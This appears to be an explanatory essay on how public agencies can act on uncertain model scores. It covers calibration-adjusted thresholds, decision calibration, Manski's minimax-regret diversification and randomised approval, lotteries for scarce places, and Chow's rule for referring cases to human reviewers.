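Doubt about a score often gives an official no reason to act differently. If scores can be wrong by 10 points, a score of 52 percent means a range of 42 to 62 percent. The midpoint is still 52, so with a threshold of 50 percent the official should act as if the score were exact. The same is true of the 96 percent claim if scores can be wrong by only 3 points, because the range of 93 to 99 percent stays below the limit of 100 percent.

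The calculation also assumes that the office doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low. If it knows that high scores tend to be too high, as they are in its own table, it should correct them before doing the calculation. A claim in the highest band should be treated as having a 40 percent chance of overpayment, which is below 95 percent without any need for a theory of regret.

### One threshold for a whole population

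An agency usually applies one threshold to everyone, so Rothblum and Yona ask which threshold is safest across a whole population. They assume the agency knows P, L and a limit on the calibration error, but nothing else about the model or the people it scores. They measure each threshold's average regret against the best threshold in hindsight, then look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret over all populations and all models whose calibration error is within the limit.

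A short formula gives the threshold for action. Let t be the ordinary threshold, L/(P + L), and let α be the largest possible difference between a score and the true rate among cases with that score.

- If t is between α and 1 − α, the threshold stays at t.
- If t is above 1 − α, it rises to 2t − (1 − α), or to 1 if that is smaller.
- If t is below α, it falls to 2t − α, or to 0 if that is larger.

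They also solve the problem for an agency that knows only the expected calibration error. The threshold t again stays the same if it is between α and 1 − α. If t is above that range, the new threshold is αt/(1 − t), up to a maximum of 1. If t is below the range, the new threshold is 1 + α − α/t, but no lower than the lowest score the model gives. With α at 10 points, the results are as follows.

| Ordinary threshold | If no score is off by more than 10 points | If scores are off by up to 10 points on average |
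|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 0% |
| 8% | 6% | about 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 92% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% |

A threshold of 100 percent means that the office should not stop any payment on the strength of a score alone.

The first version gives the same result as the single-case calculation, although the question is different. The proof shows that when the limit on error applies to every score, the worst possible population is one in which everybody has the same score, so the problem reduces to the arithmetic for one claim. When the limit applies only to the average, all of the error could fall on the claims where it does the most harm, so the threshold has to move further.

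Neither version suits the benefits office very well. The office's expected calibration error is only 2 points, so the average version keeps the threshold at 95 percent, despite the 30-point gap in the highest band.

The maximum version has the opposite fault. When α is 30 points, it would cut the office's 20 percent threshold for checks to 10 percent, although scores near 20 percent are off by only about 2.5 points.

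Rothblum and Yona ran into the same problem when they tested their thresholds on data from two trials covering 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23 percent of whom died within six months. They trained a simple model on 80 percent of the patients to predict who would die, and compared thresholds on the rest. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average version did slightly better than the ordinary threshold, but the maximum version often did worse. The model's largest errors were among the few high-risk patients, but the formula also moved thresholds for low-risk patients, for whom the model had been useful.

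They used the average version for their other tests. Adjusting the threshold helped when they trained the model on few patients. With more training data, the model was better calibrated, and assuming a large error then made it much less useful.

They also tested the model separately on patients who had been short of oxygen before or at admission, information the model did not use. It was much less well calibrated for these patients, and at some thresholds doctors would have done better to treat everyone or no one than to use it. Assuming an average error of 20 points removed nearly all of this harm.

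These are calculations on old trial data with assumed values of P and L, and no doctor treated a patient differently because of them. When comparing the two versions, the researchers also set α to the error they had measured on the test patients, which an agency would not know in advance. The results support adjusting an extreme threshold when an agency has good reason to expect large errors, for instance in a group that the developers never tested, but they don't support adding a safety margin to every threshold.

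Everything so far assumes that P and L are the same for everyone, but a stopped payment does far more harm to a person with no savings. Dominitz and Manski calculated how much such differences can matter, using four equally large groups of patients with widely different burdens of treatment. They measured welfare on a scale from 0, for untreated illness, to 1, for good health without treatment. Even when the planner knew the correct probability of illness for each group, average regret could reach 0.28 under the best single threshold. If the planner ignored the probabilities and considered only the burden of treatment, it could reach at most 0.20. Giving each group its own threshold reduced the maximum to zero.

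When a model has the wrong form, the ordinary threshold may not be the best one. In one example, moving the threshold from 50 percent to either 30 or 70 percent reduced a linear model's largest possible regret from 0.34 to 0.30.

### Decision calibration

An agency may not know the largest possible error at each score, only that the scores are right on average, either overall or within a few broad bands. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) works out how to make decisions with such partial guarantees. The paper focuses mainly on forecasts of many outcomes at once, for which the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, but the method also works for a single score.

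They start with every reality consistent with what the agency knows, where a reality is a list of the true overpayment rates at each score. If the agency has confirmed only that scores are right on average, many lists fit. Each further test rules some out, and full calibration leaves just one, in which every score is correct. The **robust rule** is the one with the best average result in its worst remaining reality. This is maximin applied to averages, so unlike Rothblum and Yona's method, it does not use regret.

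The robust rule is very cautious when the office has little information. If the office knew only that its scores were right on average across all claims, the rule would treat every claim as having a 5 percent chance of overpayment. Because that is below the 20 percent threshold, the office would check no claims and miss out on the 500 units it could have gained. If the office knew that the scores were right on average within each band, it would act on each band's average.

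Kiyani and colleagues prove that, under this rule, officials should act as if the scores were fully reliable once the scores pass a particular set of tests, known as **decision calibration**. There is one test for each action the agency could take, which checks whether the average score matches the actual rate among the cases where the scores recommend that action. An office choosing between checking a claim and leaving it alone needs only two such tests.

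Suppose the 1,000 flagged claims had an average score of 30 percent and the other 9,000 an average of 2.2 percent, and these averages matched the actual rates of overpayment in each group. Individual scores might still be badly wrong. But the flagged group would contain 300 overpayments however they were spread among its scores, so checking the whole group would always gain 300 × 4 − 700 = 500 units. The office would also always miss the same number of overpayments, 200, among the claims it didn't check.

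Any other rule based on the scores, such as skipping claims that score below 25 percent, has a worst case no better than 500. This is because the scores may all be exactly right, and then no rule can beat following them. Following the scores always gives 500, so it is the safest choice.

This argument means that an agency can test for much less than full calibration and still have grounds for acting on its scores. But it doesn't rule out a better rule. If claims scored between 20 and 25 percent were overpaid only 10 percent of the time, and higher-scoring ones more often than predicted, the flagged group could still pass its test. The office would be wasting calls on those lower-scoring claims, and would find this out only by testing them separately.

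The guarantee also covers only the decisions the agency tested. A model can be decision-calibrated for several decisions at once, but a good result for phone calls doesn't show whether the office can rely on scores above 95 percent to stop payments, which is much harder to establish. If the office had outcomes for 100 such claims and 96 were overpaid, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so the true rate could easily be below the threshold. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,500 claims.

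In practice, the averages will never match exactly. In the office's real table, the flagged claims had an average score of 34 percent and an overpayment rate of 30 percent. Kiyani and colleagues show that following the scores is still close to the safest choice when such gaps exist. The possible shortfall grows with the size of the gaps, the number of actions, and how steeply the payoffs change with the probability.

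They tested the robust rule on predictions without decision calibration. They trained small neural networks to predict daily demand for rental bikes and house prices in California, then invented a decision for each, such as whether to provide 80, 100 or 120 percent of normal bike capacity. They relied on only one guarantee, that the errors were uncorrelated with the predictions, which follows from a common way of training such models. They compared the robust rule with trusting the predictions, both on ordinary test data and on data altered to do as much damage as the guarantee allowed.

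| Average payoff | Trusting the predictions | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes, ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case for trusting | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The robust rule reduced the payoff by 2 to 4 percent in ordinary conditions and raised it by 5 to 7 percent in the worst ones. It also did slightly better on data designed to be hardest for it. Since the researchers constructed the bad conditions, the results confirm that the rule works as the theory predicts, but not that such conditions are common enough to justify the loss. An agency that can influence how its model is built would probably do better to ask for decision calibration, which makes the more complicated rule unnecessary.

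### Who sets P and L?

One objection is that nobody knows P and L, so officials can't say how many needless interviews are worth holding to catch one overpayment. Economists can estimate some of these values, and Dominitz and Manski note that health researchers use surveys to do so. But how to weigh an innocent claimant's hardship against public money is a political question, and a formula can make an official's opinion look like a technical result.

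The usual reply is that the agency has already answered the question by choosing a threshold. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) calls the actual probability of the outcome at the cutoff the **implied threshold**, and it shows how bad the agency considers one error relative to the other. An office that starts checking claims at 20 percent is treating a missed overpayment as four times as bad as a needless check, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Refusing to choose P and L therefore doesn't keep politics out of the decision.

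The reply is a good one, but an office may check 1,000 claims simply because it has staff for 1,000 checks. The threshold then reflects a budget as well as a view about claimants, and whoever set the budget may never have considered the ratio it implies.

When scores are wrong, the agency also acts on different values from the ones it meant to. Suppose officials act on claims scored at 70 percent because they think a wrongful action is a little over twice as bad as a missed overpayment. If only 40 percent of those claims are overpaid, they are in effect treating a wrongful action as two-thirds as bad. Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 would have implied that a needless investigation was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case if the scores had been calibrated, but they probably weren't, because the model flagged too many people.

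Stating the ratio openly lets outsiders check it. Philadelphia's probation and parole department decided that a homicide or attempted homicide by someone under its supervision was ten times as serious as needlessly holding someone in prison. Berk and colleagues used this ratio in a machine-learning model that forecast who would commit such crimes. Seed (2009) pointed out in a letter about their work, *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, that a ratio of 10 to 1 means a threshold of 1/11, or about 9 percent. The developers thought they had applied the ratio because the model produced about ten false positives for every false negative. But the ratio should be used to decide about each person, not to set the total number of errors of each kind.

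Because the ratio was published, Seed could total the model's errors using the department's own values, counting each missed offender as 10 people wrongly flagged. Among 33,190 people in the validation data, the model missed 198 future offenders and wrongly flagged 2,193 people, for a weighted total of 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173. Treating everyone as low risk would have given a total of 3,480, so by those values the department would have been better off without the model. Seed did not recommend dropping it, and suggested that the ratio might be too low. At 15 to 1, the two totals would have been roughly equal.

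Durham Constabulary, an English police force, also made a deliberate choice about errors when it developed HART, a machine-learning tool that sorts suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* reports that the developers, after consulting the police, built the tool to avoid labelling someone low risk who then commits a serious offence. It reports that the tool was 98 percent accurate at avoiding this error. But Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, report that on new data the tool correctly classified only 52.7 percent of the suspects who turned out to be high risk. Both figures can be true if the tool labelled most of the other high-risk suspects moderate. In their checklist for police forces, Oswald and colleagues ask forces to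 justify both a cautious approach to false negatives and the percentage of each kind of error.

Some values do not fit into P and L. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophy paper that derives the same threshold, notes that a decision-maker might also be averse to risk, give priority to people who are worse off, or care about what people deserve. Someone who believes that the state should never stop a person's income on a prediction alone rejects any trade between P and L, so a large value of L doesn't capture their view and no threshold will satisfy them.

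People who accept the trade-off but disagree about the numbers may not need to settle on exact ones. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) suggests reporting the range of cost ratios for which a policy is worthwhile. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of whether to offer donated kidneys outside the usual order, similarly fixes seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from 91 down to 10 percent.

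The benefits office could do this for the 200 claims in its highest band, of which 40 percent were overpaid. Acting on the whole band would affect one and a half claimants who were not overpaid for every overpayment caught. People with very different politics could agree that catching an overpayment justifies at least that many needless phone calls. It is much harder to defend in public the view that it justifies wrongly stopping at least that many claimants' payments.

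## What should an official do when no credible probability can be given?

Officials can use a threshold only if they have at least a rough probability to compare with it. An agency deciding whether to introduce a whole new programme often has none.

Suppose an employment office has 1,000 new job seekers. Its caseworkers currently decide who gets which help, and the office knows from long experience that 60 percent of people find work within a year. It could switch to a programme in which a model matches people to training. The evidence on the programme comes from other places and other kinds of job seekers, so the office can defend only a broad estimate that between 40 and 90 percent would find work. It can't credibly say how likely any figure in that range is, so it faces ambiguity.

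Such wide ranges can arise even when researchers have run a good trial. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives an example from the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment in which 67 percent of the preschool group later graduated from high school, against 49 percent of the control group. A government can use these figures to predict the graduation rate if it makes the programme compulsory or doesn't offer it at all. If parents can choose, the rate could be anywhere from 16 to 100 percent, unless the government assumes something about how parents choose and how children respond. The rate would reach 100 percent if every parent whose choice matters chose correctly, and would fall to 16 percent if they all chose wrongly.

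### Three rules, three answers

An official can choose a **prior**, a probability for each possible success rate, and pick the option with the best average result, or expected welfare. If the employment office treats every rate from 40 to 90 percent as equally likely, the programme's average success rate is 65 percent. This is higher than 60 percent, so the office puts everyone in the programme.

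But the office had no basis for that prior. The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed statistical decision theory between 1939 and 1950, studied maximin because of this worry, according to Manski's *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2022). Under maximin, the office compares the worst cases, which are 60 percent for present practice and 40 percent for the programme. It keeps present practice for everyone, because moving anyone to the programme would make the worst case worse.

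The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. If everyone stays with present practice and the programme would have reached 90 percent, the regret is 0.30, or 300 people who could have found work. If everyone moves and the programme reaches only 40 percent, the regret is 0.20. An office that had to treat everyone alike would therefore choose the programme, because its largest possible regret is smaller. Acting on the midpoint of the range leads to the same choice, as it does for a single claim whose score may be off.

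The office doesn't have to treat everyone alike, though. If it puts a fraction d of people in the programme, its regret is 0.30 × (1 − d) if the programme is as good as possible and 0.20 × d if it is as bad as possible. The first figure falls as d rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

d = (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.6.

The office should choose 600 people at random for the programme and leave 400 with present practice.

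| | In work if the programme achieves 40% | In work if it achieves 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays with present practice | 600 | 600 | 0.30 |
| Everyone joins the programme | 400 | 900 | 0.20 |
| 600 join, 400 stay | 480 | 780 | 0.12 |

New information also affects the three rules differently. Suppose the office learns that the programme's success rate could be as low as 25 percent. The average under an even prior drops to 57.5 percent, so an office using that prior would move all 1,000 people back to present practice. Under minimax regret, the share in the programme would fall from 60 to 46 percent. An office using maximin would change nothing, because it was already keeping everyone out of the programme.

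### Manski's case for diversification

Manski compares splitting a population in this way to holding both stocks and bonds. An investor who puts everything into one avoids one kind of mistake but may make the other on a huge scale. Holding both guarantees some mistakes but limits their size.

Manski's starkest example is an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. Only one of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. He thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. But if the disease arrives in two waves, the case for splitting is much stronger, because the agency will learn from the first wave which treatment works and can then save everyone in the second.

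He calls the repeated version **adaptive diversification**. In a made-up example, students in a school district complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades of high school. The district is considering a preparatory summer programme, and at first it knows only that the average with the programme must be between 0 and 4. Under minimax regret, it enrols 32.5 percent of the first year's students. As results come in, the range narrows, and the share rises to 40, 50 and then 70 percent. After four years the district knows that the programme's average is 3.1 grades, and it enrols everybody. If the programme had failed, the share would have gradually fallen to zero.

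This differs from the usual practice of running a small trial, often on volunteers, and then adopting the new treatment for everyone or for no one. Each year's split has the smallest possible regret for that year's students, given what the district knows at the time, so the first students don't have to make a sacrifice for later ones.

*Randomizing Regulatory Approval for Diversification and Deterrence* (Manski 2013) is about a regulator that must approve or reject applications, for example to sell a drug or put up a building. The regulator first sorts the applications into groups that look alike on paper. It approves all of a group if it knows that the group's average value to society is positive, and none if it knows that the average is negative. If the average could be anywhere from a negative number A to a positive number B, minimax regret means approving a random fraction B/(B − A) of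 the group. For projects whose average value could be anywhere from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $30 million, the fraction is 30/40, or 75 percent. The derivation assumes an infinitely large group, and Manski only conjectures that the rule works well for groups of practical size, so a regulator that sees three applications a year shouldn't rely on it.

Random approval can also discourage bad applications. Suppose that applying costs a firm 1 unit. A good project is worth 15 to the firm and 10 to society, while a bad one is worth 3 to the firm and harms society by 2. If the regulator approves one application in three, a firm with a bad project expects to gain only 1, which just covers the cost of applying, so it doesn't apply. Firms with good projects still do. Under Manski's assumptions, this lottery is better than either approving or banning everything if fewer than about 31 percent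 of projects are good. The argument applies even when the regulator has credible probabilities, but it assumes that firms know both their odds of approval and the quality of their own projects.

Diversification can even lead an agency to use an option that nobody has tested. Trials of cancer drugs often compare no drug with the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, assumes only that a higher dose works at least as well against the disease and causes at least as many side effects. These assumptions put bounds on the results of an untested middle dose. If the middle dose could turn out better or worse than the best tested one, then under minimax regret some patients get the middle dose and the rest get the best tested one. A health agency can split its patients this way, which a doctor with only one patient cannot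 do.

### Lotteries for scarce places

The employment office might also have a programme that everyone agrees is good but has room for only a quarter of the people who want it. Agencies usually score everyone and take the top quarter. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that this is often unfair and that agencies should give out some of the places by lottery.

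Their argument begins with the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it, for instance because they need or deserve it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, it seems fair to draw lots. If their chances of survival are 51 and 49 percent, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, although the second patient's claim is nearly as strong. Broome therefore proposes a weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims a better chance but still gives those with weaker claims some chance.

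Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objects that a weighted lottery will sometimes pick someone with a very weak claim over someone with a very strong one. It would be hard to defend giving a kidney to a patient with a 1 percent chance of survival when another had a 99 percent chance. Jain and colleagues accept this and suggest a partial lottery instead. People with the strongest claims would get places automatically, those with the weakest would get none, and those near the cut-off would enter the lottery.

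The case for a lottery gets stronger when a model estimates the claims, because a small difference in score may be just noise. If several employers or agencies use similar models, the same people may also lose every time. In one of the paper's simulations, with three or more decision-makers, a partial lottery reduced the proportion of people rejected by all of them by over 20 percent. The decision-makers achieved about 2 percent less of what they wanted.

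Jain and colleagues tested the idea on Swiss records of 78,294 people who had received no help with finding work in 2003. They trained models to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year, and imagined a programme with places for a quarter of the people. Overall, 44 percent stayed unemployed that long, compared with 63.3 percent of the quarter with the highest scores. Giving half the places to the highest scorers and filling the rest by lottery from people on either side of the cut-off lowered the percentage among those given places by just 0.8 points.

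Another version uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the lottery. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People ranked in the top quarter by all 11 models got a place. Those ranked there by only some of the models entered a lottery, and their chance of winning depended on how many models had ranked them there. With random forests, a common type of model, the lottery filled 32 percent of the places but lowered the success rate by only 0.2 points. A lottery of the same size among people near the cut-off lowered it by 0.6 points. An agency that has already trained several models to see how often they disagree could use this version with little extra work.

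The lotteries lose little here partly because the models aren't very good. Choosing at random would have found 44 percent, so the models add about 19 points, and the first lottery loses less than one of those points. A lottery would lose more if the model separated people more sharply around the cut-off. The test also measures who would stay unemployed, and they may not be the people training would help most.

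A lottery can help with that last problem, because it creates groups that an agency can compare fairly. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for programmes with waiting lists, developed with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The agency randomly assigns each applicant to a higher- or lower-priority queue, with odds based on the applicant's risk score. It then serves the queues in order of priority as money becomes available. People in greater need still tend to get help sooner, and the agency can estimate how much the help achieves.

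If everyone on a list is qualified, ranking them may not even serve the agency's own goals. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that there are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally good when measured by how many qualified people get a place. An agency that always takes the 10 highest scorers is treating one of these selections as the correct one.

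Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument for lotteries, because a defendant isn't competing with other defendants and is owed a judgement on their own case. The same reasoning seems to apply to benefits that people are entitled to by law. A benefits office may have to ration places on a training course, but it has no reason to use a lottery to decide who receives payments it owes.

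### Is it fair to treat similar people differently?

Manski reports that nobody objects when he recommends diversification to investors, but many people object when he recommends it for the treatment of human beings. They say it violates the principle of treating equals equally. He answers that the principle has two meanings. Diversification satisfies it in one sense, because everyone has the same chance of each treatment before the random draw, but not in the other, because people get different treatments afterward.

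Democracies usually insist on equality in the second sense. Two Americans with the same income and deductions owe the same tax, and a lottery over tax rates would be outrageous. But democracies accept lotteries for some things, including jury service, tax audits, immigration visas and places at popular schools. The United States also used one to decide whom to draft during the Vietnam War.

These examples only partly answer the objection. As Manski admits, governments didn't adopt those lotteries to deal with uncertainty about which treatment was better. The closest parallel is a randomised medical trial, where patients have normally agreed to take part. An employment office that assigned 600 people to an unproven programme, and cut their benefits if they didn't attend, would be experimenting on people who had no choice. It could ask for volunteers instead, but it would then learn mainly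 how the programme affects people who volunteer.

On the other hand, treating everyone the same can still harm them. If the office puts all 1,000 people in the programme and it turns out badly, 200 more of them will be out of work.

Two caseworkers often decide the same case differently, but Jain and colleagues reject this inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery. It doesn't give people chances in proportion to their claims, and prejudice often causes the same groups to get the unfavorable decisions.

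Whether the public would accept a lottery probably depends on what is at stake. Works cited in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describe lotteries at research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation. Hospitals used lotteries to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments. In both cases there was clearly not enough for everyone. An office would find it harder to explain to a job seeker that it had chosen between two programmes at random because it didn't know which was better.

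Officials may also have selfish reasons for avoiding regret. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom others will judge once they know the outcome. Under ambiguity, this regulator limits or delays approval of new products even when no new information is coming. An agency that adopts minimax regret should therefore be clear that it is counting losses to the public, not its own embarrassment.

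### How little can an agency randomise?

The 60 percent answer assumes that the employment office knows the exact ends of its range. In practice, the office would have to estimate them from a study, and those estimates would be subject to chance. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, work out what the rules recommend in this case. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give a simpler version that an agency could calculate itself.

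Suppose a study estimates how many percentage points better the programme is than present practice, with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 5 points. The study took place in another region, so the true difference here could be up to k points higher or lower than it was there. What the official should do depends on how k compares with about 1.25 times the standard error, which is 6.3 points.

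If k is below 6.3, an office following minimax regret puts everyone in the programme when the estimate is positive and no one when it is negative, just as it would if the two regions were identical. If k is above 6.3, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. With k at 10, for example, an estimated gain of 5 points means sending 77 percent of people to the programme under one of these rules and 79 percent under another. For an estimated gain of 10 points, the figures are 100 and 95 percent. The largest average regret is 5 points under both rules, so the office can't use minimax regret to choose between them.

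This means minimax regret may not always give an agency one objective answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that splits people least often, since many policymakers would rather not split them at all. They prove that a broad class of minimax-regret rules contains exactly one such rule. In the example, this is the rule that gives 77 and 100 percent, which splits people only when the estimate is between −9.4 and 9.4 points.

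An office that refused to split people could follow the sign of the estimate. In this example, its largest average regret would be about 5.3 points instead of 5, which seems a small increase to accept for a simpler policy. But if the study were much larger and the standard error only 1 point, its largest average regret would be about 7.9 points, while the best rule would still keep it to 5. This is because the chance error in a small study already works a little like a lottery, and a precise study removes that error.

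Qiu and Stoye apply the method to a Colombian programme that paid for poor students to go to college if they passed two fixed cut-offs, one for ability and one for family wealth. They ask whether the government should have raised the ability cut-off. The available data show the programme's effect only on students at the cut-offs, so estimating the effect on students further above them requires an assumption about how quickly it changes. On their estimates, raising the cut-off would have lost about $6,300 for each student excluded. They tried nine combinations of assumptions and sizes of increase. The resulting rule was to leave the cut-off alone in five of them and to raise it with a probability of between 6 and 24 percent in the other four.

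The paper says openly that the exercise involves "leaps of faith". The result is still useful, because the recommendation was a clear no in most of the cases considered, and only large doubts about the assumption changed it. A government that got an answer of 6 percent could reasonably treat it as a no.

### Problems with maximin and with regret

A more basic problem is that maximin can make evidence worthless. Suppose the employment office must decide in advance how to respond to a pilot of the programme. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a maximin official will plan to keep present practice whatever the pilot shows. The official judges each plan by its average result in the worst possible world, where the programme does harm. Even in that world the pilot will sometimes look good by chance, so a plan to adopt the programme after a good pilot does worse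 on average than a plan never to adopt it.

An official could avoid this by running the pilot, working out a new range, and only then applying maximin. If the bottom of the range had risen above 60 percent, the official would choose the programme. But the official would have to treat the new range as certain, which a pilot never fully justifies. Manski also warns, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, that always favouring present practice can stop a society from finding out whether new policies are any good.

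One test for ruling out foolish plans is to reject any plan that another one beats or equals in every possible world. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data can't settle which option is better, every plan passes this test, even a plan to adopt a programme only if its results look terrible.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, because the choice can depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the office has to treat everyone alike, and only the two extreme cases are possible. It should again choose the programme, whose largest regret is 20 points, compared with 30 for present practice. Then someone suggests a wage subsidy that would get 85 percent of people into work if the programme's rate is 40 percent, but only 30 percent if the programme's rate is 90 percent.

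| Success rate | If the programme achieves 40% | If it achieves 90% | Largest regret without the subsidy | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 60% | 60% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Programme | 40% | 90% | 20 points | 45 points |
| Wage subsidy | 85% | 30% | – | 60 points |

The subsidy is the worst of the three by this measure, so the office doesn't choose it. But adding it to the list changes the office's choice from adopting the programme to keeping present practice. Neither maximin nor expected welfare can produce this kind of reversal, because under both rules an option's score doesn't depend on the other options.

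A defender of minimax regret can reply that regret is meant to measure how far an outcome falls short of the best that was possible, and that a new option changes what is possible. This reply is fair if the subsidy is a serious proposal, but much weaker if someone added it to the list to block the programme. An agency that uses the rule should therefore settle its list of options before anyone does the calculation, and check whether adding or removing a plausible option would change the answer.

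### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians think an official should choose a prior even when the evidence for it is weak. They can point out that minimax regret uses only the two ends of the range. If the 90 percent figure comes from one unusually favorable trial and everything else suggests about 55, an official who considers only the extremes ignores useful evidence.

The prior often doesn't need to be exact, either. If the programme's success rate must be either 40 or 90 percent, the programme is better on average than present practice whenever the chance that the rate is 90 percent is above 40 percent. Two officials who put that chance at 50 and 80 percent can both support the programme without settling their disagreement.

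Bayesians can also diversify, as Manski acknowledges. They will do so if they care more about avoiding very bad results than about achieving very good ones. For instance, the office might judge results by proportional change, so that falling from 60 to 40 percent is as bad as rising from 60 to 90 is good. If it considers the two cases equally likely, the best policy is to put half the people in the programme. Minimax regret, applied to the same proportional scale, also recommends half. Much of the case for splitting people therefore doesn't depend on giving up probabilities.

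Manski finds a prior appealing only when there is a credible basis for it. But the ends of a range are also a matter of judgement, and he has written that an assumption is credible "to the degree that someone thinks it so". The office has to defend 40 and 90 percent to sceptics much as a Bayesian has to defend a prior. Still, two figures are easier to defend than a probability for every figure in between, especially for a public agency whose officials, claimants and ministers may have different beliefs.

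An office can do the calculation both ways. If every prior its staff take seriously favours the programme, it can adopt the programme without settling the philosophical question. If the priors disagree, the choice depends on a belief that the evidence doesn't support, and splitting people between the options or paying for a better study makes more sense. Manski recommends a similar approach to assumptions, in which analysts start with the weakest ones, then add stronger ones and see which of them change the decision.

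### When the rules can't be applied

Some decisions can't usefully be split among different policies. A government could set different emissions rules for different firms, but all their carbon would enter the same atmosphere, so the government couldn't limit the damage from a bad rule to the firms under it. A national ozone limit is similar because, although states can sometimes try different policies and learn from one another, pollution crosses their borders. For such decisions, minimax regret means choosing one policy for everyone, and the official loses most of the protection that diversification provides.

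All three rules also require a list of options and their possible results. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that governments deciding whether and how to use AI often can't write one. People disagree about what counts as AI, the systems can behave in ways their designers didn't foresee, and the technology changes faster than policy. Nordström recommends that officials pay attention to how they frame the problem and when they decide, instead of relying on a formula. The argument seems too pessimistic for the employment office, which has two programmes and a number it wants to increase. It better describes a ministry that is thinking of giving all its staff a general-purpose language model and can't say in advance what they will use it for.

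## When should a model withhold its answer and pass the case to a person?

An official can usually find out more about an uncertain case, so the model can decide the clear cases and abstain on the others, passing them to a person. The office still has to choose which cases to pass on, because reviewers cost money and also make mistakes.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications for a heating grant. A model estimates the probability that each applicant is eligible, and the office wants the model to decide most applications without a reviewer.

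### Chow's rule

The standard rule for deciding when a model should refer a case to a person is **Chow's rule**, which Chow set out in papers published in 1957 and 1970. It assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and a fixed amount, d, to a referral (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*).

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a referral carries a loss of d. Let q be the probability of the likelier answer. If the model decides, it will be wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss is also 1 − q. The office should therefore refer the case when this loss is greater than d, that is, when q is below 1 − d.

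The expected loss from a referral, d, has to include reviewers' mistakes as well as their time. If reviewers get 15 percent of cases wrong and their time on each case counts as 0.02 of a wrong decision, d is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. The office should refer an application when the more likely answer has a probability below 0.83, that is, when the probability of eligibility is between 0.17 and 0.83. If that probability is 0.60, letting the model decide has an expected loss of 0.40, more than twice that of a referral. If it is 0.90, the expected loss is 0.10, and a reviewer would be more likely than the model to get the case wrong.

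The office doesn't need exact probabilities to decide which cases to refer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once a probability is known to be above the upper cut-off, it makes no difference whether it is 88 or 96 percent. But an overconfident model will keep cases that it should refer. The scores in the benefits office's highest band were far too high, yet Chow's rule would treat a claim scored at 85 percent in that band as too clear to need a reviewer.

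If one mistake is worse than the other, the range of probabilities that should go to a reviewer is no longer symmetrical around 50 percent. For stopped payments, a wrongful stop cost 19 and a missed overpayment cost 1. Suppose a referral costs 0.5 in total, and let p be the probability that the claim is overpaid. Leaving the payment alone costs p on average, so a referral costs less when p is above 50 percent. Stopping the payment costs 19 × (1 − p) on average, so a referral costs less until p reaches about 97 percent. The office should therefore send reviewers every claim between 50 and 97 percent. If it had no reviewers, it would stop payments at 95 percent or above and leave all other claims alone.

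### Cases that people also find hard

The 15 percent is probably the least reliable number in the grant example. An office may know how often its reviewers are wrong overall, but the model will send them mainly difficult cases.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured the effect of passing an AI system's less confident cases to people. The system and 475 online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The system was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the workers' majority verdict, based on five or six ratings per sentence, was right 80.6 percent. When the researchers used the system's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62 percent and the workers' verdict for the other 280 sentences, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent.

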